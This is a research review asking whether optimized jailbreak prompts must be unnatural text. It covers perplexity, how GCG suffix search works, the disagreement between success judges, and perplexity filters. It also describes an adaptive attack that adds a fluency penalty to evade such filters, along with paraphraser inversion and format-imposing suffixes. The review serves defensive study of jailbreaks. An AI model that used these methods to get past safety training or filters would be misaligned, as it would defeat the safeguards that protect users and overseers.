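# Whether Optimized Jailbreak Prompts Must Leave the Natural Text Distribution

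## What does it mean for a prompt to leave the natural text distribution?

A large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers build a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, they fit the model to a vast, loosely filtered collection of text, and it learns to continue nearly anything people write, including dangerous instructions. The second stage is safety training. In the usual procedure, as Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) describe it in *Mission Impossible*, developers fine-tune the model on example answers, train a second model to score answers by human preferences, and then adjust the chat model by reinforcement learning so that its answers score well. After this training, the model should refuse a request for help with, say, a poisoning.

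A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Users found the early ones by trial and error and shared them on social media, often as role-play. In 2023 Zou and colleagues automated the work with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) describes as gradient guidance combined with random search. GCG searches for a short string of tokens, called an optimized suffix, that the attacker appends to the harmful request. It optimizes for an answer without a refusal and doesn't require the suffix to resemble language, so the results were mostly gibberish. Defenders could therefore block improbable prompts, which gave attackers a reason to look for prompts that pass for normal writing. How well they can do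 this depends first on what "natural text" means.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is the standard measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* defines it as the inverse of the text's probability, normalized by length. If the model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, each computed from the tokens before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

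If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.0025, the inverse of that is 400, and the fourth root of 400 gives a perplexity of about 4.5. The text is about as hard to predict as one with four or five equally likely options at every step. Without the root, every long text would look improbable, because each additional token multiplies the product by a number below one. Many papers instead report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over the tokens (here about 1.5 in natural logarithms). It ranks texts in the same order.

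Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so a claim that a prompt is improbable is incomplete unless it names the model. The chapter illustrates this with an invented language of three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third assigns "red red red red blue" a perplexity of 3, while a model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each assigns it 1.89. The gap can be far wider on real text. Three simple models, fitted to the same 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, used zero, one and two preceding words to predict the next, and gave the same held-out articles perplexities of 962, 170 and 109 respectively. Neural models also differ from one another, and *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this among its objections to using them to judge jailbreak prompts.

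Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of improbable text. Suppose that ninety tokens of a prompt have probability 0.25 each and ten consecutive tokens have probability 0.001 each. The whole prompt has a perplexity of about 7, compared with 4 for a text made only of the more probable tokens, while the ten improbable tokens alone have a perplexity of 1,000. Jain and colleagues therefore also split prompts into short stretches and measured the perplexity of the most improbable one, called windowed perplexity.

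### Four things that "natural" can mean

Papers on jailbreaks call prompts natural, fluent, coherent or in-distribution, and these words cover at least four properties. A prompt can be probable, meaning that a specified language model assigns it high probability. It can be readable, meaning that a person finds it grammatical and meaningful. It can be ordinary, meaning that it resembles the prompts real users send. It can also be covered by safety training, meaning that the refusals the model learned from its training examples carry over to it. These properties often occur together, so people conflate them, but each can occur without the others.

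A prompt can be unusual because its perplexity is suspiciously low. If a message repeats the word "tea" two hundred times, a modern language model gives each "tea" after the first few a probability close to one. The message therefore has very low perplexity, yet hardly any user would send it. Similarly, in the three-colour language, an endless run of "red" has a perplexity of 1.25 under the model that favours red, lower than any text with some variety in it. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) found that inputs with suffixes optimized against a perplexity defence had much lower perplexity than natural prompts.

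Text can also be easy for people to read but improbable under a model. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137 and "This film is bad" 237. A single typing error in the last word of the first sentence raises its perplexity to 1,045. Dialect has a similar effect on a larger scale. A Scot's neighbours would understand "I'm fair wabbit the day" to mean that she is worn out today, but such sentences are rare in the text that developers collect. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) put standard American English questions into other varieties of English and found substantially higher perplexity, with the steepest rise for Singaporean English. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*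 (2024) also found higher perplexity for African American Vernacular English on three models of that year. *Classist Tools* (2024) found that dialogue from British and American shows had higher perplexity when the speakers were of lower socioeconomic status.

Ordinary prompts can also be improbable, so a filter that blocks improbable prompts will block some harmless ones. *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (2026) took 5,000 harmless English requests that users had typed into a public chat service and computed their perplexity under four open models from 2023 and 2024. One request in ten scored above 245 under Mistral-7B, above 304 under Llama-3-70B, above 378 under Llama-3-8B and above 536 under Qwen2.5-7B. The requests were the same each time, so the differences come from the models. A filter that used any of these values as the threshold for its model would wrongly block a tenth of the harmless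 requests, which is a false positive rate of 10%. Jain and colleagues, working with five models from 2023, set their threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. On harmless instructions, their filter's false positive rate averaged about 6% for whole prompts and 9% for windowed perplexity, and they judged that dropping one harmless query in ten would be untenable.

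Su and colleagues similarly distinguish prompts that people can understand, which they call plausible, from prompts that could come from the source of the training text. Their example is a question about who James Bond is, followed by a few random symbols. Readers can still understand the question, even though the string would not appear in a corpus.

Coverage by safety training is the hardest property to observe because developers seldom publish their safety training data. A prompt can lack coverage and still be natural in the other senses. Suppose a developer trains a model never to reveal how novels end, using only direct questions such as "How does the book end?" A user then asks for a letter that the heroine sends to her sister ten years after the last chapter. This request is probable, readable and of a kind that users send every day, but the training may not cover it. *Jailbroken*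 (2023) called this gap mismatched generalization and proposed it as one of two explanations for why safety training fails. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the diagnosis. Training can also cover text that is unnatural in every other sense, for instance when developers train the model to refuse prompts with gibberish suffixes.

None of these properties has a built-in cutoff, so whether a prompt has left natural text depends on the threshold someone chooses. Neural language models give every string a nonzero probability, and readers disagree about what is grammatical.

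### Unusual inputs and chosen inputs

In machine learning, distribution shift means that the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on. The Scottish user above is an example. She doesn't choose her words to make the model fail, and if the model does worse with Scots than with standard English, a tester can detect this by measuring its average performance on a sample of Scots prompts.

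Worst-case search is different because someone looks for the input that fails and uses it, so an average is a poor guide. Suppose a model refuses a request in all but one of every 100,000 natural wordings. A tester who tries a thousand wordings will most likely see no failure. The attack that Jain and colleagues studied had a budget of 513,000 model evaluations, and even that many random guesses would find about five working prompts. Real attacks are less random because they use feedback from the model to choose the next attempt.

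The example also shows that a worst-case input need not involve a distribution shift. The one wording in 100,000 that works may be as probable and readable as the rest. The dispute over fluent jailbreaks, which are both probable and readable, is about whether such wordings exist for a given model and whether a search can find them.

Research on image classifiers, which gave this field most of its ideas, usually requires attackers to keep the altered picture close to the original so that people notice nothing. Jain and colleagues point out that this constraint makes little sense for chatbots, since nobody inspects the inputs, and they propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead. An attacker on a chatbot therefore has no reason to write naturally unless a filter blocks unnatural prompts. Su and colleagues split a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a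 query that asks for it, and they let the attacker change only the query. This captures a condition that most work on jailbreaks takes for granted, that the prompt must still obtain an answer to the original request.

### How success is judged

The usual score for a jailbreak method is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the method obtains a compliant answer. The person or program that decides which answers comply is called the judge. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, which is what researchers want to know about and would be something like an expert's ruling on whether the answer breaks the developer's policy.

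Judges of jailbreak success differ a great deal. The oldest type searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts a success when it finds none. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this keyword method with a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, and with a language model, Qwen3-30B, that followed a written rubric on whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. They ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three models, Llama 2-7B and Vicuna-7B from 2023 and Qwen3-8B from 2025. The table pools their counts over the three models for three of the attacks and for the requests with no attack.

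| Attack in Nguyen and colleagues | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting in prose | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Unmodified request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack looks nearly perfect under one judge and nearly worthless under another. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's answers and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Such answers contain no refusal phrases, but they don't help with the request. In the first two rows, which matter more here, a searched suffix beats persuasive prose three to one under the classifier but loses to it by half under the rubric, so whether readable attacks look weaker than gibberish depends on the judge. The comparison is also rough, because the persuasion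 attack had five tries per request and the suffix had one, and the study makes no claim of statistical significance.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six widely used judges on answers that people had already labelled. One of them, JailbreakRadar, accepts an answer that makes some progress towards the harmful goal, even if it is incomplete or written as fiction. StrongREJECT, the source of the rubric above, gives refusals zero and grades other answers on how specific and convincing they are. JADES breaks the request into weighted sub-questions and marks the answer to each. A vague short story about a burglary could pass by JailbreakRadar's definition and fail by the other two.

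The rest is error. Mu gave the same underlying language model to every judge that needed one, and they still matched the human labels to very different degrees. JADES did best, with 92.3% agreement on a set of 400 answers, and it counted 5.8% of the failed ones as successes. The same group built JADES and that set, but JADES also did best on a second set. An error of that size matters most for weak attacks. If an attack works on 10% of requests, a judge that catches every real success and counts 5.8% of the failures as successes will give a success rate of about 15%. On the second set, 330 answers without any outright refusal, the JailbreakBench judge agreed with people 85.5% of the time, but labelling every answer a failure would have scored 78%. More than a third of the answers it counted as successes were failures by the human labels.

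Judges also do worse on material unlike what their designers tested them on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for each pairing of model and attack, and many performed close to random guessing. One reason it gives is that adversarial prompts can produce distorted, high-perplexity answers. If so, a judge may err in different directions on answers to gibberish and answers to prose, and some of the measured gap between the two kinds of attack would come from the judge. This is an inference, since the study did not set out to compare them. *MT-JailBench* (2026), which covers multi-turn attacks, counted a success only when three judges agreed, and success rates fell most for the methods whose own judges had been the most permissive.

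Success rates also depend on the number of attempts. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes roughly 60% over 90 tries. They also sent Llama 2 each of the 50 requests 100 times, unmodified, using the default sampling settings of a common program for running models. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, and the rubric judge found one for half of them. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated. Papers also use different denominators, with some counting requests and others, such as *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), counting conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable only when they estimate the same quantity and the judges measure it validly. Few comparisons between gibberish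 and fluent attacks meet both conditions.

### Three claims of different strength

People who say that optimized jailbreaks leave natural text may have any of three claims in mind.

The weakest claim is that an unconstrained search usually ends in unnatural text. This describes a search method, and the result can change with the objective or the starting string. One can test the claim by running the search on many requests and comparing the perplexity of the results, under a stated model, with that of real users' prompts. Asking people to read the results would also test the claim for readability.

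The majority claim is that most successful prompts, among all that exist, lie outside natural text. Search results can't establish this, because a search does not sample evenly from the successful prompts. The claim is also close to trivial if taken literally, because natural strings are such a small share of all strings. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 strings of twenty tokens. If natural text has a perplexity of 100, it has about 100 likely options at each step, so only about 10^40 of those strings are natural. Natural strings could succeed a billion times as often as the others and still be a tiny minority of the successes. A more informative claim would compare how often strings drawn from natural text succeed with how often random strings do. Testing this requires sampling both kinds and judging the answers in the same way.

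The necessity claim is that every successful jailbreak prompt lies outside natural text. Only this claim would let a defender block all jailbreaks by blocking unnatural prompts, and the defense's usefulness would still depend on its false positive rate. A single fluent jailbreak refutes the claim for the model it works on, provided the judge was right to score it as a success and "natural" is explicitly defined. When a model has weak safety training, no search is needed to refute the claim, because some plain requests already succeed. Nguyen and colleagues' rubric judge scored 12 of the 50 unmodified requests as successes against Vicuna. The claim is therefore only interesting for models that reliably refuse plain requests.

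The claim that optimized jailbreak prompts must leave the natural text distribution is much harder to support than to refute, because support requires either a proof or a search thorough enough for its failure to count as evidence. In 2023, Jain and colleagues added low perplexity to the attacker's objective and found that the search could not achieve both low perplexity and a successful jailbreak. They attributed this to the weakness of the optimizers then available and left open whether stronger ones would succeed.

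## Why does unrestricted token search produce gibberish?

A modified form of GCG could not find prompts that both had low perplexity and jailbroke the model. The original GCG produces gibberish largely because of how it searches, so its output is weak evidence about which jailbreaks exist.

### What GCG searches for

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, leave the harmful request unchanged and append a 20-token suffix, the only part the search may change. The search maximizes the probability that the answer opens by agreeing and restating the request, on the theory that a model that has begun to agree will usually go on to comply. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, because a request has many possible answers and a suffix fitted to one of them would serve only that request. The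 restatement matters because a suffix could otherwise get the model to agree by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke instead.

If x is the request with its suffix, and t₁, …, t_H are the tokens of the desired opening, the search minimizes

loss(x) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x)

This formula does not include the probability of the suffix itself, so GCG ranks a line of prose and a string of gibberish equally if they have the same loss.

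Each round starts from the current suffix. For every position, the search computes a gradient, which estimates how much the loss would fall if each other token in the vocabulary stood there instead. The estimate is rough, so GCG uses it only to draw up a shortlist for each position. It then samples single-token swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the best one. AutoPrompt, an older method, picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. That difference matters a good deal. A single GCG suffix, optimized over 25 harmful requests, worked on 84% of new requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, while AutoPrompt's worked on 35%. (Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success.)

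Suffixes optimized on open models also worked on commercial models from 2023. At least one of several suffixes succeeded for 86.6% of 388 requests against GPT-3.5 and 46.9% against GPT-4, but only 2.1% against Claude 2. Under the rubric judge in Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 comparison, GCG did much worse than it did here against the two GPT models.

### How rare natural strings are

Natural strings are a tiny minority of all twenty-token strings, as the earlier count showed. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) gives the Llama tokenizer's vocabulary as 32,000 tokens. With that vocabulary, at most about one twenty-token suffix in 10^50 has a perplexity of 100 or less. If success had nothing to do with fluency, a search that ignored fluency would practically never end on natural text.

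Natural text could still contain jailbreaks. If only one in 10^30 of the roughly 10^40 natural suffixes jailbroke the model, there would be ten billion natural jailbreaks of that length.

Success and fluency are also somewhat related. Zou and colleagues noticed that one suffix contained a legible English fragment that roughly restated the goal of the search, even though the search started from an arbitrary string. They also observed anecdotally that such structure is more likely when the search covers several requests and models. English instructions evidently lower the loss sometimes, but not reliably enough to make a whole suffix readable.

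Exotic symbols are only part of the problem. Melamed and colleagues, who used GCG for harmless prompts, removed about 15,000 tokens that did not occur in an English corpus. The resulting prompts contained fewer special characters, but the remaining 17,000 tokens still form about 10^85 strings of length twenty, nearly all of them gibberish.

Measurements of GCG's output are consistent with this explanation. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used Vicuna-13B to measure the perplexity of GCG suffixes. The mean over five runs was 287,884 for suffixes optimized against Vicuna-7B, 615,979 for Guanaco-7B and 8,603 for Pythia-12B. In a separate experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the mean was 338,283, with a standard deviation of about 170,000. The median for ordinary user prompts was 126.

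A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would assign every text a perplexity of 32,000. Vicuna-13B assigned the Vicuna-7B suffixes a perplexity about nine times as high. A language model can do worse than uniform guessing because it puts most of its probability on plausible continuations, which seldom include haphazard tokens. The figure for Pythia was much lower, perhaps because Pythia already complied with 84% of the unmodified requests, which left the search little to do.

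### Swaps and gradients

Even if GCG started from a well-formed sentence, it would tend to break it. If "The dogs bark at night" would work better as a jailbreak than "The dog barks at night", GCG would need two changes to reach it, and either one alone makes the sentence ungrammatical. GCG changes one token at a time, and nothing favors the second change unless it also lowers the loss. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how changing a token early in a sentence can change the meaning of everything after it, whereas changing one pixel hardly changes a picture. In some positions, there is also almost no natural alternative to the existing word. After "once upon a", almost the only natural next word is "time", so any swap there that helps the attack will damage the sentence.

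The shortlist causes a separate problem because the gradient estimates each token's effect on the loss but doesn't account for whether the token fits its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this at a single position, where the top five tokens by gradient alone were nearly unreadable as continuations, while the top five by language-model probability alone read well but hardly helped the jailbreak. A fluent token that would also have helped can therefore be dropped before the search computes its exact loss.

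This explains why a fluency penalty at the final selection is not enough. When Zhu and colleagues added one, the mean perplexity of the Vicuna-7B suffixes fell from 287,884 to 1,143, still about nine times the median for user prompts. Their own method, AutoDAN (Zhu), also considers fluency when making the shortlist and builds the suffix from left to right.

### Why models respond to gibberish

This explains how GCG arrives at gibberish, but not why gibberish works. Unintelligible prompts could elicit a chosen output before anyone used them for jailbreaks. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) traces them back to papers from 2019 and 2020, when researchers hoped to use them for tasks such as extracting facts from models.

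One explanation is that safety training never covered gibberish strings. Zou and colleagues observe that most safety training prepares models for tricks that people write by hand, which fits the idea of mismatched generalization. But unfamiliarity can't be the full explanation, because an arbitrary odd suffix does little. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) appended twenty exclamation marks to 100 harmful prompts and compared the model's final internal state with its state after the exclamation marks alone. The correlation was near zero, but it was high when they used GCG suffixes instead, so the GCG suffix strongly shaped the state from which the model produces its answer.

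The rival explanation is that gibberish carries information that the model can use and people can't read. Melamed and colleagues tested this with harmless prompts. They sampled 100 answers from Vicuna-7B to an ordinary instruction, such as one asking for two ways to aerate soil, then used GCG to look for another prompt that made those answers as probable as possible. They compared the two prompts using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average drop in the log probability of the answers when the new prompt replaces the original. It is zero when both prompts produce the same distribution of answers. For the soil instruction, a garbled prompt had a divergence of 3.7, compared with 19.4 for a fluent prompt that GPT-4 reconstructed from the answers.

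Across 100 instructions, when the search started from GPT-4's reconstruction, the garbled prompt came closer to the original than that reconstruction did in 92% of cases. When the search started from arbitrary tokens, this fell to 54%. The garbled prompts found on Vicuna also worked on other models. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to 75 of the 100 answers from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4 itself, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku.

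The examples that Melamed and colleagues print still contain recognizable topic words, which may account for part of the transfer. To check whether a few such words explain the whole effect, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder. This generally changed the model's behaviour more for garbled prompts than for natural ones, so the odd tokens matter too, at least for the model on which the search ran. Sensitivity to word order varied by model family. Their search failed completely on some instructions, and they studied imitation of harmless prompts, which may not work the same way as overriding a refusal.

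*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models can learn from such text. It replaced the instructions in LIMA, a small, carefully chosen training set, with unreadable equivalents found by search, and fine-tuned three models on the result. In comparisons with the same models trained on the natural instructions, Llama-3-8B won 49.78% of the time, Gemma-2-9B 47.13% and Llama-3-70B 52.22%, where 50% means parity. Parity is weaker evidence than it looks because the replacement left the answers unchanged, and the models would score equally if they learned mainly from those.

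The paper proposes that models filter out the irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. This fits poorly with the placeholder test, in which few tokens were dispensable. The two studies used different search methods and models, so both findings may hold.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a jailbreak suffix can work by imposing a style on the answer. They rewrote the answers to 1,000 harmless prompts either as poems or as point-by-point lists. Using only harmless prompts, they searched for one suffix per style that would produce that style whatever the prompt, then attached each suffix to 520 harmful requests. With GPT-4-turbo as judge, the list suffix succeeded on 67.8% of the harmful requests against Llama-2-7B and 88.3% against Mistral-7B. The poem suffix succeeded on 66.8% against Mistral but 0.0% against Llama-2, even though it turned 88.4% of Llama-2's harmless answers into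 poems. Imposing a style is therefore not enough, because the style also has to work against refusal. Zhao and colleagues suspect that lists do so because harmful requests often ask for step-by-step instructions.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for suffixes on harmful requests and then checking how they changed the answers to harmless ones. One suffix produced bullet points in 78.6% of harmless answers and jailbroke Llama-2 on 77.8% of harmful requests. A storytelling suffix, made of numerical vectors that no user could type, jailbroke Llama-2 on 93.5% of harmful requests but produced stories in only 28.6% of harmless answers, so storytelling can hardly explain its success. Many of the suffixes showed no recognizable style. The researchers concede that these may have no such feature, or one that people fail to notice.

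Wang and Qi (2025) provide some support in *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*. They found suffixes that each drew the same answer format, such as numbered steps or the layout of a mathematical theorem, from different harmful requests. Four that they selected as examples worked on 76% to 96% of requests other than the one used in the search. However, their search objective gives extra weight to formatting words, which favours this kind of suffix.

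Work on the internals of models suggests that optimized suffixes share some common mechanism, but it has not identified that mechanism. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. For pairs of suffixes optimized on different models, an average of 36% of the features most active for either suffix were most active for both, compared with 9% when a suffix was paired with random text. The search therefore does not land on arbitrary strings, but the overlap doesn't show which features weaken refusal, if any of them do. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) looked in more detail at a single suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. Of the 100 suffixes generated for the study, only that one stood out as working across a wide range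 of harmful prompts.

If suffixes work by conveying a style or an instruction, ordinary words might convey it too. Zhao and colleagues found partial support for this without using a suffix. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless examples with list-style answers, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to 72.7%, compared with 0.5% after fine-tuning on a random set of harmless examples. Zou and colleagues told the model in plain English to begin its answer with agreement, which is close to what GCG optimizes for. This succeeded on 5.7% of requests against GPT-3.5 and 13.1% against GPT-4, while the best single suffix reached 47.4% and 34.5%. The gibberish worked better than the plain request, but this compares the result of a long search with a single unoptimized sentence.

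## How well do perplexity filters catch gibberish prompts?

GCG suffixes usually have perplexities in the thousands or far higher, while the median user prompt in Zhu and colleagues' sample scored 126, so a perplexity filter should separate the two easily. Two studies tested this in 2023, soon after GCG appeared. The models attacked in these studies are now several generations old, so the attack success rates are out of date. The detection results are less dated, because detection depends mainly on the text and on the model that scores it.

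### Scoring prompts with GPT-2

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG against Vicuna-7B on 67 harmful requests and used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of the 1,407 prompts they collected. They counted prompts as attacks based on intent, whether or not they worked, so their figures measure detection and not how many jailbreaks a filter prevents. Some prompts still ended in the twenty exclamation marks from which the search starts. These had a perplexity below 18, because repeated exclamation marks are easy to predict, and the researchers set them aside because they hadn't jailbroken anything. Every other GCG prompt scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the GCG strings scored above 1,000.

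The comparison set contained about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven sources, including reading passages with questions, training instructions, code searches and about 7,000 messages people had sent to GPT-4. Most prompts in ordinary English had low perplexity, but some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the GCG prompts. Many of these were very short. Others contained code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words from other languages.

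Perplexity is erratic on short prompts because one improbable token can dominate the average. The misspelled four-word sentence from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* has a GPT-2 perplexity of 1,045, which would have exceeded the study's best single threshold of about 1,000. GCG prompts are never that short because they consist of a full request followed by a long suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier, built from many small decision trees, on both perplexity and length.

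They compared the detectors by F2 score, which counts a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm. If a detector catches C attacks, misses M and wrongly flags H harmless prompts, then

F2 = 5C / (5C + 4M + H)

| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

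On the test data, the classifier caught 355 GCG prompts and missed 4, a detection rate of 98.9%. Alon and Kamfonas report 96.2% because they mistakenly include ten of the harmless exclamation-mark prompts in the total. They also write that every missed attack was a handwritten jailbreak, but their table lists the 4 missed GCG prompts. The classifier did miss all 23 handwritten jailbreaks, because these read like ordinary text.

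They don't report how many harmless prompts each detector flagged, but the F2 scores limit how many there could have been. The detector that caught 355 attacks and missed 4 scored 99.1%, which allows at most one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. The plain threshold of 400 scored 87.0%, which allows at most about 270, or 1%. Since the test data contained only 359 GCG prompts, the threshold could have raised three false alarms for every four attacks. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, a 1% false positive rate would produce about a hundred false alarms for each attack caught.

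The classifier's near-perfect score probably overstates how well it would do in a real chat service. Two thirds of the harmless prompts came from a single collection of training instructions, and only 4% came from conversations with a chatbot. The 1,407 GCG prompts included about twenty suffixes for each request. Alon and Kamfonas don't mention keeping each request's suffixes together when they split the data, so many test prompts may have closely resembled prompts in the training set.

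### Whole prompts and windows

Jain and colleagues optimized suffixes on Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B and sent them to five chat models, each of which scored the perplexity of the prompts it received. At most 1% of these prompts passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed filter, which scored the text in stretches of ten tokens.

The whole-prompt filter did this well partly because the prompts were short. The harmful requests were about a sentence long, so a twenty-token suffix made up much of the text. In a longer prompt, the same suffix can disappear into the average. Suppose that a prompt has 200 tokens, of which 180 are ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 and the other 20 are gibberish with a perplexity of 10,000. The average of the logarithms is

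(180 × ln 20 + 20 × ln 10,000) / 200 ≈ 3.62

and e^3.62 is about 37. A filter with a threshold of 400 or 1,000 would pass this prompt. If the attacker added ordinary text until the prompt was 2,000 tokens long, its perplexity would fall to about 21, almost the same as without the suffix.

A 20-token window that covers exactly the gibberish suffix has a perplexity of 10,000. If a window boundary splits the suffix in half, however, two windows each contain ten gibberish and ten ordinary tokens, and each has a perplexity of about 447. Ten-token windows avoid this because at least one must lie entirely inside a 20-token suffix. Jain and colleagues tried several window lengths against suffixes of different lengths and also found that ten tokens worked best on average.

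Short windows make false alarms more likely for the same reason short prompts do, and a long harmless prompt contains many windows, each of which could trigger the filter. False positive rates averaged 6% for whole prompts and 9% for windows, but they varied widely by model. They ranged from 3% for Falcon to 11% for Vicuna on whole prompts, and were about 2.5% for ChatGLM and 16% for Guanaco on windows. Part of this spread may come from the thresholds, because each was based on a maximum that a single oddly worded harmful request could set. Jain and colleagues suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them.

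Later tests on gibberish are consistent with the two studies. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the current documentation for a filter that developers can add to their chatbots, describes a rule that scores only the beginning and end of a prompt and skips prompts of 20 words or fewer. The rule catches 49 of 50 GCG-style attacks, but this result was guaranteed because NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same attacks. The false positive rate of 0.04% on harmless prompts is more informative. It is higher for prompts that contain code or languages other than English, but it suggests that checking only where GCG puts its suffix, and only in longer prompts, removes most false alarms on English text.

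*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested perplexity thresholds on two Gemini 1.5 models as a defense against instructions that an attacker hides in an email the model retrieves. The thresholds worked extremely well against attacks from a search that produced unreadable tokens, but poorly against attacks that people could read. According to the paper, the filter may add almost no computation, because a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt.

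### An attempt to get past the filter

Catching GCG prompts is a weak test, because GCG makes no attempt to look natural. Jain and colleagues therefore also played an attacker who knows everything about the filter. They changed what GCG minimizes to

loss = (1 − α) × jailbreak loss + α × log perplexity of the suffix

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. At α = 0 this is ordinary GCG, and at α = 1 the search ignores the jailbreak. They tried six weights on 100 harmful requests.

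Without the penalty, almost no prompts passed either filter. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At that weight, the attack worked about as well as sending the harmful request with no suffix, and at higher weights it worked worse.

They also tried shorter suffixes, which leave less gibberish for the filter to find. The results at a weight of 0.1 are averages over models:

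| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

The ten-token suffixes did best at both passing the filter and jailbreaking the model, so the attack failed less completely than the results for longer suffixes suggest. If the two outcomes were independent, about one attempt in six would achieve both, and an attacker could make several attempts. The true rate is probably lower, because the more fluent suffixes are likely to be the weaker ones. The 52% success rate is also hard to interpret, because unmodified requests succeeded 5% of the time on Vicuna, 31% on Guanaco and 78% on Falcon, so some of the successes would have happened without any attack. Jain and colleagues also judged success by keyword matching, which often counts useless answers as successes.

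The same optimizer did defeat another defense in the study, in which a second model paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the chat model. Paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no suffix. But when the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the paraphrasing model, GCG found an input that made that model output an attack suffix, token for token. GCG only had to make one particular text probable, which is the kind of problem it solves well. To beat the perplexity filter, it has to find a suffix that jailbreaks the model and is itself probable, and a change that helps with one often hurts the other.

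Jain and colleagues gave further reasons to expect evasion to stay difficult. Attacks on image classifiers can succeed after a single gradient computation, while GCG needs thousands of model evaluations. They estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation, so a defense that multiplies the computation again could matter in practice. A longer suffix doesn't necessarily help the attacker, because the number of possible strings grows while the number the attacker can test stays the same. An attacker on a commercial chatbot also usually can't see the filter's parameters, and they noted that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID get much of their security from keeping their models secret.

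### Precedents from image recognition

Jain and colleagues acknowledged that earlier work on image classifiers gave little reason for optimism about detecting attacks. They cited *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), which examined ten methods for spotting altered images and broke all of them, mostly by choosing a better objective for the attack. They also cited a theoretical result from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021).

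Tramèr proved that anyone with a detector that is robust to alterations of size ε can build a classifier that is robust to alterations of size ε/2. The classifier receives a possibly altered image and searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts. The search always succeeds because the original image is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector's guarantee implies that the label it assigns to that image is correct. The search is far too slow to use, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr found that the claims made for 12 of 14 published detectors would imply classifiers far more robust than any known, so those claims were probably overstated.

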